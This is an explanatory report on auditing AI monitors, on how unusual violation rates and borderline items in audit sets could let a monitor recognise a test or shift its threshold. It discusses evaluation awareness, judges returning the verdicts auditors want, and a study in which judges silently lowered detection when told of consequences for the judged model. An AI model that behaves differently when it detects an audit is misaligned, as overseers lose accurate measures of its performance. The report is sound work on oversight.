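# How violation rates and item difficulty can reveal an audit to an AI monitor

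## What does an AI monitor judge, and why do its audits look different?

An AI monitor is an AI model that judges the outputs or actions of other AI models and flags those that break a policy. Companies use monitors on chatbot conversations, classroom software and the commands of programming agents. Researchers also call them graders, judges or classifiers. An item is a violation if it breaks the policy and benign otherwise. The items a monitor judges in real use are its production traffic. Almost all of that traffic is benign, so operators learn little from watching a monitor work about what it misses. They therefore audit it by running it on an audit set, a collection of items whose correct labels they know or can establish later, and counting its mistakes.

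Audit sets usually contain far more violations than production traffic, and more cases on which a sensible judge could go either way. There are good statistical reasons for both differences. But a capable monitor could use either one to recognize an audit, and either could shift its verdicts even if it doesn't. The audit's error rates would then no longer describe how the monitor performs in production.

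### From input to verdict

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that stands in for a human approver. Claude Code is a programming agent, an AI model that writes code and runs commands on a user's computer, and the monitor checks the riskier commands before they run. In one example, adapted from the company's incident log, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a codebase, some stored on the user's machine and some on a server shared with colleagues. The agent lists the branches on the server, selects some by matching a pattern, and issues a command to delete them.

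The item is that command together with the conversation leading up to it. The monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose, which might persuade the monitor to approve, and the results of earlier commands, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. The monitor first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. It reads the same input again and reasons about it before deciding only if the first pass flags the command. In this case, the monitor blocks the command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. The agent receives the refusal with the reason and looks for a safer way.

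Another kind of monitor, tested in *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), reads a task and another model's solution and judges whether the solution contains misbehaviour. All these monitors have a decision boundary, the point at which the verdict changes from benign to violation, and some items lie closer to it than others. A command that posts passwords to an outside website is an obvious violation. A case is harder to judge when a user says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to shared code) and the agent overwrites the code's recorded history, because the user may not have agreed to that. In most of the missed violations that Anthropic examined, the monitor had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A set's difficulty profile is how its items are spread between obvious cases and cases near the boundary.

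### Counting the errors

Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 production items, of which 10 are violations. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Violations | Benign items |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 99,590 |

Sensitivity is the share of violations that the monitor flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The miss rate is the share it fails to flag, the other 20%. The false positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags, 400 of 99,990, or 0.4%. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of items in the stream that are violations, 10 of 100,000, or 0.01%.

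Sensitivity depends only on the left-hand column, and the false positive rate only on the right-hand column. Adding more violations of the same kind therefore changes neither, provided that the monitor treats each item the same way regardless of what surrounds it. Much auditing practice depends on this assumption.

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, however, depends on how common violations are. In the table it is 8 out of 408, about 2%. On a set of 500 violations and 500 benign items, the same monitor would flag about 400 of the violations and 2 of the benign items, for a precision of 99.5%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of predictive monitoring, allows for this by recomputing precision at an assumed base rate of 8%. Precision falls further at lower rates. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), an account of 21 AI evaluators in production at the education company MagicSchool,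 reports that once real failures become rare, even a 1% false positive rate produces enough false alarms to swamp them and overwhelm the analysts who review the flags.

### Why auditors add violations

Ten violations per 100,000 items is a realistic base rate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, measured rates of that order for several kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 items contains one violation on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. A sample with one violation can only yield a miss rate of 0% or 100%. To estimate a true miss rate of 20% to within eight percentage points, an auditor needs about 100 violations, which means establishing the correct label for each item in a random sample of a million. At a minute per item, that would take roughly eight years of full-time work.

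Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, make the same point about classifiers in general: errors in production are so rare that plain random sampling makes poor use of a limited labelling budget. Williams and colleagues note that even a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million.

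Benign items are easier to collect than real violations. Anthropic estimated its monitor's false positive rate, 0.4%, from 10,000 real commands in its employees' sessions. It had only 52 real violations for estimating the miss rate, because each one requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label the attempt. The monitor missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic also generated 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, of which the monitor missed 5.7%. That estimate is much more precise, but it measures the miss rate on synthetic data leaks, not on real violations.

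Raising the share of violations above the production base rate, sometimes far above it, is called enrichment. Yang and colleagues built their benchmark from 1,505 violations and paired each with a benign solution to the same task, so half of all items are violations. Medicine adopted the same practice earlier. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, and makers must show that it helps the doctors who read those images. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) permits makers to use a set of past cases with extra disease when the disease is very rare, since a trial in ordinary clinical conditions may then be impractical.

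### Why auditors add borderline items

Adding violations to an audit does little to distinguish monitors if every monitor catches them. For example, one monitor might catch 99% of obvious violations and 80% of borderline ones, while another catches 98% and 50%. An auditor would need about 2,300 obvious violations per monitor to tell the two apart, but only about 40 borderline ones. These figures assume separate items for each monitor, the usual 5% significance level, and 80% statistical power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

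Easy items can also hide a serious weakness. Yang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to detect safety and permission violations in code. Its miss rate on those violations fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate on code that exploited loopholes in the task rose to 86%. An auditor who tested only safety and permission violations would have judged the monitor perfect. The example also shows that difficulty depends partly on the monitor, since one model may misclassify an item that another classifies easily.

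The FDA uses the term "stress test" for a study with more challenging cases than routine practice would supply, as long as they still come from the population the device is meant for. It advises against choosing cases based on the device's own performance. The same caution applies to monitors, because a set built from one monitor's past mistakes will make a rival that makes different mistakes look better than it is. Obvious violations are still useful for a narrower purpose. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* recommends keeping a pool of severe cases that should always fail, to check that an evaluator with fewer false alarms still catches the worst violations.

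Choosing hard items changes what an audit's miss rate measures. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a miss rate of 7% on synthetic attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to find the monitor's weak points, and warns against taking it as the miss rate on real traffic. An auditor who knows how the items were chosen can often correct for the selection by weighting the results, but weighting can't correct for a monitor that behaved differently during the audit.

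### Two routes to a misleading audit

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of violations in an audit and 80% of comparable violations in production. At ten violations per 100,000 items, the audit predicts one miss in every 200,000 items, but production will have four misses in the same number of items. This gap can occur even when the auditor's arithmetic and labels are correct, because the monitor applied a different standard in the audit.

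This can happen through recognition, when the monitor notices a cue and infers that it is being tested. A cue is any feature of an item or a stream that is more common in tests than in production. The ability or tendency to recognize a test is called evaluation awareness. The monitor might then take more care than usual, or less, or return the verdicts it expects the auditor to want. Williams and colleagues count this among the reasons why tests before a model's release can misstate its risks, though they are concerned with the model under test, not the monitor judging it.

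It can also happen through a threshold shift, without the monitor considering whether it is being tested. A monitor that has just seen many violations may treat the next doubtful item as more likely to be a violation, and flag it. After a long run of benign items, it may let the same item pass. This isn't necessarily a defect, since a judge that accounts for base rates should behave somewhat like this. AI judges' standards do shift for other reasons, such as a change of prompt. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026), a stricter prompt stopped one model from inventing preferences between equally good answers, which it had done in 26% of judgments. The same prompt cut its success at spotting a slightly better answer from 94% to 50%. The data were too sparse to tell whether only the threshold had moved or the model had also become worse at telling answers apart.

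The two routes can be hard to separate, as studies of doctors who read medical images show. The FDA warns of "context bias", in which an unusual share of diseased cases alters readers' interpretations, and of readers who are "tipped off" to that share and change their behaviour. Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2019), in *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, asked five radiologists to read 200 mammograms, 20 of them with cancer, without telling them the proportion. With no limit on recalls, the readers recalled a median of 25% of cases for further examination, against an Australian standard of 10% for first screenings. They may have expected extra cancers in a laboratory study, but they also knew that no patient depended on their answers and lacked the earlier images they would normally consult. The study cannot separate these explanations. The first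 also combines both routes, because readers who know they are in a study expect more cancers and so lower their threshold. When the researchers capped recalls at 10%, median sensitivity fell from 0.80 to 0.55, while the share of healthy cases that readers correctly passed rose from 0.81 to 0.95. A change of standard can therefore change both error rates substantially, even with the same images and readers.

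The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Disguising the items may keep a monitor from recognizing an audit, but the monitor can still adjust its threshold to a stream in which half the items are violations. Its written reasoning won't reliably show whether it has recognized the audit or adjusted its threshold. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told judge models that low scores would lead to the retraining or decommissioning of the model they were judging. Detection of unsafe content fell by up to 9.8 percentage points, and none of the judges' reasoning acknowledged the consequences, even though the prompt stated them explicitly, which is a much blunter cue than a change in the mix of items.

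### How much of the stream the monitor sees

Whether the mix can affect a monitor at all depends on what reaches it, and three situations need separate treatment.

In the simplest setup, the monitor judges one item per call, with a fresh context and no record of earlier calls. Williams and colleagues ran a detector this way, giving it each conversation in a new context window to classify as real traffic or a test. Such a monitor cannot observe the base rate of violations, so it cannot adjust its threshold to match. Any single call would look the same whether the audit set contained ten violations or five thousand. The monitor can still recognize an audit, but only from the item itself, including how borderline the item is.

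Operators may instead put many items in one context, for instance to save money. The monitor can then compare items and count suspicious ones, so both the violation rate and the items' difficulty can reveal the audit. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), which studies AI judges of multi-agent systems, finds that verdicts can reflect how the evaluation is set up as well as the system being evaluated. It recommends comparing judgments made with and without the other agents' answers in view. Claude Code's monitor falls between this case and the previous one. It rules on one command at a time, but its input includes the agent's earlier commands in the session, so an audit session packed with dangerous commands would look different from ordinary work.

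A monitor with memory across calls has the most evidence for recognizing an audit. It might keep notes, retrieve past cases or undergo further training on its own verdicts. Over weeks it could estimate the normal violation rate and notice when the rate jumps. Human reviewers always work with memory, so designers of reader studies have to leave time between readings of the same images. The FDA recommends at least four weeks, and Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues left two months.

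Human behaviour also drifts within a single session. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers approve or refuse an agent's commands and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts, while the AI monitor's block rate stayed flat. Habit and fatigue could explain the decline just as well as a falling expectation of danger. Evidence from human readers is therefore most relevant to monitors that carry a history from item to item, and much less relevant to a monitor that judges each item without that history.

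## How much more common are violations in audit sets than in production?

A monitor can notice an unusual violation rate only if the audit's rate differs clearly from the rate it normally sees. The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which has published both production and test rates for the same models. For GPT-5.4, a ChatGPT model released in March 2026, between 0.004% and 0.11% of production replies were violations, depending on the policy. In a test set of difficult conversations, the share ranged from zero to 21%. For policies with any violations in the test set, violations were roughly 60 to 1,200 times as common there as in production.

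### Two rates for the same model

Williams and colleagues measured the production rates to check their forecasts of each model's behaviour. The test rates come from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of production conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, that error rates on this set are "not representative of average production traffic". Each item is one reply by the model. The last column below divides the test rate by the production rate.

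| Policy | Production violations per 100,000 replies | Violations in Challenging Prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence (graphic depictions) | 13.7 | 16.9% | about 1,200 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 1.3% | about 350 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 21.0% | about 330 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 3.4% | about 280 |
| Violent wrongdoing (help with violent crime) | 15.9 | 2.9% | about 180 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 5.7% | about 150 |
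| Sexual content | 110.2 | 6.7% | about 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 0.0% | none observed |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 0.0% | none observed |

The mix of violations also differs. Sexual content is the most common violation in production but the third most common in the test set, behind harassment and violence.

Part of the gap may come from product safeguards rather than the choice of conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company runs Challenging Prompts on the model alone, without the other safeguards it uses in its products. Those safeguards may stop some violations in production that the test would count.

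Challenging Prompts also tests the chat model, not a monitor. A monitor that read every reply in the set would encounter violations at the rates in the table. Auditors of monitors often use sets with higher rates, because they can select items by label. If an auditor used GPT-5.4's replies to build a set that was half violations, like that of Yang and colleagues, sexual-content violations would be about 450 times as common as in production, and self-harm violations about 13,500 times as common.

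### When the test set contains no violations

GPT-5.4 had no violations for extremism or non-violent wrongdoing in the test set, but it had both kinds in production. A set built from earlier models' failures can stop producing violations as newer models learn to handle those conversations, while other conversations still cause failures in production. A monitor reading such a set would see nothing unusual in the violation rate, but the auditor couldn't use the set to measure the monitor's sensitivity.

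Finding no violations can also reflect a small sample. Later models' extremism scores in the GPT-5.6 report (92.5%, 96.2% and 98.1% of replies without a violation) are consistent with four, two and one violations in a set of 53 conversations. If the set was that small for GPT-5.4 too, its true violation rate could be as high as about 5%, more than 1,000 times the production rate, despite the score of zero.

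Test rates are a poor guide to production rates. Williams and colleagues fitted the relationship between the two on three earlier models and used it to predict GPT-5.4's production rates. For non-violent wrongdoing, the fit predicted 0.7 violations per 100,000 replies, and the measured rate was 11.4. In 13 cases, a production rate changed by at least half between successive models, and the test rate moved in the same direction in only seven of them.

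### How OpenAI measured the production rates

The researchers sampled about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 from two weeks in March 2026, and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models. They removed identifying information and had GPT-5 Thinking grade only the last reply in each conversation, using separate instructions for each type of misbehaviour.

The sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, employees' conversations, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with file attachments, and all traffic from Codex (OpenAI's programming agent) and from other companies' software. The rates therefore describe ordinary consumer chat and could be quite different elsewhere.

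Even 700,000 conversations contain few violations of the rarer kinds. The self-harm rate of 3.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about 26 flagged replies, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000 from sampling error alone.

Rates also change over time. Hate violations went from 11.4 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 38.0 with GPT-5.1, 17.8 with GPT-5.2 and 39.0 with GPT-5.4, all within about eight months. Self-harm violations stayed between 3.7 and 5.6. Rates also varied from week to week within a single model's deployment. For the median category, this weekly variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, though the largest changes occurred between models. This comparison excludes GPT-5.4 because the data covered too little of its deployment. OpenAI was also updating the models' standing instructions during these periods, so changes in what users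 asked for may not explain all of the weekly variation.

A monitor with memory would therefore see the violation rate change somewhat even without an audit. But a doubling or tripling is small compared with the ratios in the table.

Test rates can also change over time. OpenAI reported a violation rate of 16.3% for GPT-5.1 for non-violent wrongdoing on Challenging Prompts in its March 2026 report, and 1.0% in its July report. OpenAI warns that policies, graders and datasets change between reports, but doesn't say which caused this drop.

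### Public chat logs and safety benchmarks

Researchers outside the company have measured violation rates in public collections of real conversations, mostly by counting toxic messages. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sampled the opening messages that users sent to a public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot. The researchers labelled the messages themselves, except those that an automated tool rated very unlikely to be toxic. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offered free access to ChatGPT without an account, in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected conversations that users of five chatbots had shared through public links. The WildChat and ShareChat figures below are the proportions that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged.

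| Collection | Items | Share toxic or flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | User messages | 7.1% | Lin and colleagues |
| WildChat | User messages | 6.1% | Zhao and colleagues |
| WildChat | Chatbot replies | 5.2% | Zhao and colleagues |
| ShareChat | User messages | 2.9% | Yan and colleagues |
| ShareChat | Chatbot replies | 3.2% | Yan and colleagues |

By comparison, GPT-5.4's nine production rates add up to 0.27% of replies, and the true total is lower if some replies broke two policies. The public logs contain older models' replies, and "toxic" is a different standard from a violation of OpenAI's policies. The users differ too. In WildChat, 88.5% of the flagged user messages were sexual, and 211 users sent the same prompt, designed to get around the model's restrictions, 3,903 times in total.

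An experiment in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* suggests that users' requests are not the main reason for the difference. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had recent OpenAI models write new final replies in about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then graded the replies by OpenAI's categories. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates were on average within about a factor of three of production rates, so newer models and different standards probably account for much of the difference. The match was far worse for misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat's short conversations.

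Benchmarks for monitors contain many more violations than any of these logs. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built a test set in which 754 of 1,699 prompts, or 44%, are harmful. For their training data, they used the moderation tool's labels to select 944 harmful and 944 benign prompts from WildChat and another public log, LMSYS-Chat-1M. That tool flags about 6% of user messages in WildChat and 3% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, so balancing made harmful prompts roughly eight to sixteen times as common. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) merges nine datasets into a benchmark of 32,460 items, with balanced numbers of safe and unsafe ones.

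Monitors often learn from enriched data as well. The training set in *DT-Guard* (2026) is 39% unsafe and 5.5% borderline by design. The share of unsafe training data can affect a monitor's verdicts. *TWGuard* (2026) compares two versions of a monitor for Taiwanese users, one trained on data with its natural unsafe rate of 7.2% and the other on a balanced set. The first version raised fewer false alarms and caught slightly fewer violations. If a monitor was trained on balanced data, an enriched audit may resemble its training data more than production does.

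### Weighting results by real-world prevalence

Because benchmarks don't reflect how often each kind of violation occurs, their raw scores can give a misleading picture of risk. After reviewing 210 safety benchmarks, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, proposed a simple adjustment:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × real-world prevalence

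The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests in the benchmark that the model declines, and prevalence is the share of real user messages that fall in the same category. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 19.4% of requests for sexual content and 15.2% of requests involving violence or extremism. These failure rates are similar, but in WildChat the first category makes up 5.93% of user messages and the second 0.79%. The calibrated frequencies are therefore about 1,150 and 120 per 100,000 messages, almost a tenfold difference. (These figures follow the paper's appendix, since its main text mixes up the two categories.)

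A monitor that misses 10% of violations in every category will let through about 11 sexual-content violations per 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies but only 0.4 self-harm violations.

Yu and colleagues present the adjustment as an illustration of relative risk, not a precise estimate, and OpenAI's figures support that caution. Multiplying GPT-5.4's Challenging Prompts rates by the WildChat prevalences gives predictions that are too high for sexual content (397 violations per 100,000 replies, against 110 measured) and violence (134 against 14), and too low for hate (8 against 39) and self-harm (0.7 against 3.7). These predictions are wrong by factors of roughly four to ten. The categories don't match exactly, and the test conversations were chosen because models failed on them, so they aren't typical requests. Prevalence weighting corrects the proportions between categories, but it can't make the test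 items representative within each category.

### How a grader's mistakes distort a low rate

The measured production rates depend on graders that also make mistakes. If π is the true violation rate, s the grader's sensitivity and f its false positive rate, the share of replies that it flags is

measured rate = sπ + f(1 − π)

When violations are very rare, the second term is almost equal to f and can be larger than the first. If the grader wrongly flagged one benign reply in 10,000, about 10 of the 13.7 violence violations per 100,000 replies would be false flags, and only 3.7 would be correct. The same false positive rate would hardly affect the test set's 16.9%, so the true ratio would be about 4,600, not 1,200.

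Missed violations have less effect on the ratio. A grader that caught only half of the violations in each setting would halve both rates and leave the ratio unchanged. These kinds of grader error therefore make the published ratios more likely to be too low than too high.

Confirming with 95% confidence that a grader's false positive rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 benign replies without a single false flag. Williams and colleagues describe their graders as validated but possibly imperfect, and OpenAI cautions that the labels may have limited precision for rare behaviours. Checking a sample of verdicts by hand makes it possible to correct the estimate.

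*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's forecasts were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the rates it later measured. But OpenAI used the same graders for both, so the comparison would not reveal a consistent grading error.

Results from older detectors show how large such errors can be. On the ToxicChat data, Lin and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation tool of the time caught 11.7% of toxic messages, and 84.3% of its flags were correct. Counting its flags would therefore have put the toxicity rate at about a seventh of the true figure. HateBERT, a model trained to detect abusive language, caught 77.3% of toxic messages, but only 6.3% of its flags were correct, so its count would have been about twelve times the true figure. In WildChat, at least one of two detectors flagged 10.46% of user messages, and both flagged 3.73%. Zhao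 and colleagues checked messages that only one detector had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each detector was missing many violations.

Changes in method also make rates hard to compare over time. Before GPT-5.4's release, OpenAI forecast the equivalent of 46.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies. After improving the simulation, it lowered the forecast to 36.5, and the measured rate was 63.4. Four months later, it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model may produce far fewer violations, but OpenAI had also changed its simulation significantly, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

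### Why there is no single production rate

Even a perfect grader would find different violation rates across products and types of violation. Among the five products in ShareChat, the moderation tool flagged 1.8% of replies on Perplexity, which people use mainly for search, and 6.3% on Grok. In two weeks of GPT-5.4 traffic, the graders found 322 replies per 100,000 in which the model presented information as true despite indicating otherwise in its reasoning, almost 90 times the rate of self-harm violations in the same conversations.

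The violation rate also depends on the unit being counted. Suppose that 1% of replies are violations and every conversation contains five replies. If every reply in an affected conversation is a violation, 1% of conversations contain one. If no conversation contains more than one violation, the figure is 5%. The difference is larger for agents, which can take hundreds of actions in a session. If one session in 100 contains a single violation among 300 actions, a monitor that judges whole sessions has a base rate of 1%, and a monitor that judges each action separately has a base rate of one in 30,000. An audit set with a 1% violation rate would match the first monitor's rate in production but would have 300 times the second's.

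## How does the difficulty of audit items differ from that of production items?

An audit set can match production's violation rate and still contain items that are much harder or much easier to judge. Audit items are often harder, because auditors have several reasons to collect cases near the decision boundary. But violations written for a test can also be more obvious than real ones. The choice of items can greatly change a monitor's measured miss rate. Claude Code's monitor missed 5.7% of the violations in Anthropic's synthetic test set. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested the same monitor on deliberately ambiguous cases, and it missed 70.3% of the violations it judged.

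### Measuring difficulty

To compare difficulty profiles, an auditor needs to measure how hard each item is. The measure can come from the monitor's own scores, disagreement among human labellers, or a statistical model of many judges' verdicts.

Many monitors compute a score, such as the probability that an item is a violation, and flag the item if the score passes a threshold. A histogram of the scores shows how many items lie near that threshold. Drawing one requires no labels, so an auditor can do it as easily for production traffic as for an audit set. Claude Code's monitor returns verdicts instead of scores, but disagreement between its two passes can serve as a rough substitute. In Anthropic's test on real sessions, the quick pass flagged 8.5% of benign commands and the reasoning pass cut this to 0.4%, so the two passes disagreed on about 8% of benign commands.

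A score histogram can't reveal confident mistakes, because a violation that the monitor scores as almost certainly benign looks like an easy item. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, give an example from tests of models that read images. A user asks for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains, once from above a rail yard and once while standing on the track. A small model, Qwen3.5-2B, assigned a probability of danger of 8.5% to the safe scene and 26.9% to the dangerous one. It ranked the scenes correctly but classified both as safe because the threshold was 50%, and neither score would look borderline on a histogram.

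Disagreement among human labellers identifies items whose correct verdict is debatable, and it doesn't depend on any monitor. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) used it with ASSEBench, a collection of recorded AI agent sessions that annotators had each labelled under both a strict and a lenient standard. They called a session ambiguous if its two labels differed, which happened in about 10% of sessions.

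But people and AI judges often find different items hard. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 open models rate 1,600 news summaries that people had already rated. They measured difficulty by how far the ratings strayed from what each summary's overall quality and each rater's strictness would predict. People and models agreed moderately on which summaries were good (a rank correlation of 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement) but barely on which judgments were hard (0.09). With only expert raters and the larger models, agreement on quality rose to 0.69, while agreement on difficulty stayed at 0.09. The largest model had only 14 billion parameters, so stronger monitors might differ.

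Item response theory, which test designers use for exams, places judges and items on one scale. In its simplest form, the probability that a judge labels an item correctly is

P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the judge's ability and b is the item's difficulty. A judge whose ability equals the item's difficulty is right half the time, and one whose ability is two units higher is right 88% of the time. The values of b across a set of items form the set's difficulty profile.

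*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted a version of this model to the verdicts of 17 open LLMs that graded students' science answers. Estimates of each grader's ability from two halves of the answers correlated at above 0.99. Estimates of each answer's difficulty from two halves of the graders correlated at only 0.79, because each estimate rested on eight or nine verdicts.

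On the hardest fifth of one dataset, five of the models were right between 2% and 17% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing among the five possible labels. This is partly a result of the method, which rates an answer as hard when graders get it wrong. But an error in the answer key or a mistake shared by all the graders would produce the same pattern, and the method can't distinguish these from real difficulty. Its scale also depends on the pool of graders, so estimates from small models may not apply to a stronger monitor.

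This form of the model needs correct labels, which production traffic lacks. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a form that works from verdicts alone. Applied to a monitor, it becomes

P(flag) = σ(α(x − β))

where x is the item's severity, β is the monitor's threshold, and α measures how sharply the monitor separates mild items from severe ones. Borderline items are those with x close to β. An auditor could fit this to production traffic by running several judges on it. But if all the judges shared a blind spot, the violations they overlooked would appear clearly benign.

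### How audit sets fill up with borderline items

Keeping past errors is the most direct way to collect borderline items, and OpenAI built Challenging Prompts this way. A monitor's audit set could be built the same way. Suppose that 2% of production items are borderline, and that the monitor errs on 20% of those but on only 0.1% of the rest. About 80% of its errors would then be borderline items, so an audit set made up of those errors would have about 40 times production's share of them.

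Auditors also remove easy items once they stop being informative. In its report on ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, OpenAI notes that recent models handled its standard safety test almost perfectly. The test no longer showed small changes between models, so OpenAI introduced a harder one and planned to stop publishing the old results. Similarly, Weng and colleagues raised the ambiguous share of their ASSEBench sample from about 10% to 50% to have enough ambiguous sessions for adequate statistical power.

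Matched pairs put benign items close to the boundary too. An author writes a violation and a benign item that differ only in the detail that makes one a violation, as in the two train scenes. Few benign items in ordinary traffic resemble a violation so closely, so a monitor will usually raise more false alarms on matched pairs than in production.

But pairing doesn't guarantee difficulty. In MSSBench, the image benchmark that includes the train scenes, unsafe photographs tend to be larger files than safe ones. Barrios and Barrios found that a rule calling a photograph unsafe only if its longest side exceeds 640 pixels labels 82.3% of the benchmark's chat cases correctly. That matches or beats six of the seven commercial models they tested. The rule does no better than chance on a corrected subset that the researchers released. An item can therefore be hard to judge on its content but easy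 for a model that has picked up an accidental pattern.

### When test violations are too obvious

A violation written for a test has to be labeled beyond dispute, and the easiest way to ensure that is to make it blatant. Real violations don't have to be clear-cut. The results for Claude Code's monitor are consistent with this difference, although they don't isolate its effect. The first three rows below come from Anthropic's March 2026 report, and the last from Ji and colleagues.

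| Items | How the testers obtained them | Violations missed | Benign items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real commands | Employees' ordinary sessions | – | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later | 17% | – |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Generated for the test, many with disguises | 5.7% | – |
| 160 ambiguous actions | Tasks that leave the limits of the user's permission unclear | 70.3% | 31.9% |

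In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. The monitor missed real overeager actions about three times as often as synthetic leaks. Although the real sample was small, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The monitor's two passes also disagreed more often on the real cases. The quick pass missed 6.6% of real violations, and the reasoning pass then wrongly cleared about another 10%. For synthetic violations, the figures were 1.8% and about 4%.

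The two sets also contain different kinds of violation, so the gap may not come from synthetic items being easier. Data leaks are almost always wrong, but whether an overeager action is wrong depends on whether the user consented to it. A fair comparison would need real and synthetic examples of the same violation. The real set also includes only violations that somebody noticed. Unnoticed violations may be harder to detect, so the monitor's true miss rate on overeager actions could be above 17%.

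Synthetic violations can be hard to catch. Before Anthropic strengthened the monitor, it missed 12% of Apollo Research's synthetic attacks. The monitor also missed 11% of the clearly dangerous commands that Anthropic planted in its study of paid testers, and the testers approved 86% of those commands. How obvious a violation seems to its author therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a monitor or a person will catch it.

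### What the ambiguous cases measure

Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests for routine software maintenance in which the user's goal is clear but the permitted targets, the possible damage or the level of risk is not. Claude Code responded with 253 actions that changed something. Across all of them, the product let through 81.0% of violations (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). This includes 93 actions of a kind the product allows without consulting the monitor. The monitor judged the other 160, missing 70.3% of violations and flagging 31.9% of benign actions, about 80 times its false positive rate in ordinary sessions. The researchers attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to the workload and don't think the two results contradict each other.

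A later study suggests that many of these violations were hard to detect because the monitor lacked information. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same tasks on a newer version of Claude Code and on two other programming agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The products' monitors missed 54%, 93% and 80% of violations respectively. But for 132 of the 143 violations, the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in the results of earlier commands. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The benchmark's answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, so deleting a colleague's files counted as a violation.

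When the researchers added the missing rule to each request and had the monitors judge the same actions again, miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false alarms also fell. Switching to a stronger model without adding the rule did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to give verdicts and the product treats a refusal as a block.

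Under item response theory, these actions would count as very hard, but the monitor would have needed more than better judgment to classify them correctly. An auditor who counts them as monitor errors is partly measuring how vague the requests were. To estimate the production miss rate from such errors, the auditor would also need to know how often real users are equally vague.

### Unstable verdicts

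A monitor can give different verdicts on the same borderline item even when nothing else changes. In Yang, Zhou and colleagues' experiments, Claude Code's monitor judged the same 24 violations three times, with the same user requests. It missed 13, 10 and 16, so its measured miss rate ranged from 42% to 67%.

Weng and colleagues studied this instability in four small commercial models that judged agents' sessions as safe or unsafe. When a judge reread the same session under the same policy, 0.7% to 6.8% of pairs of verdicts disagreed, depending on the judge. The researchers also reworded the policy, with three annotators confirming that its meaning hadn't changed, and separately replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. The table shows how many verdicts changed on clear and ambiguous ASSEBench items. The figures for rewording exclude the changes expected from repetition alone.

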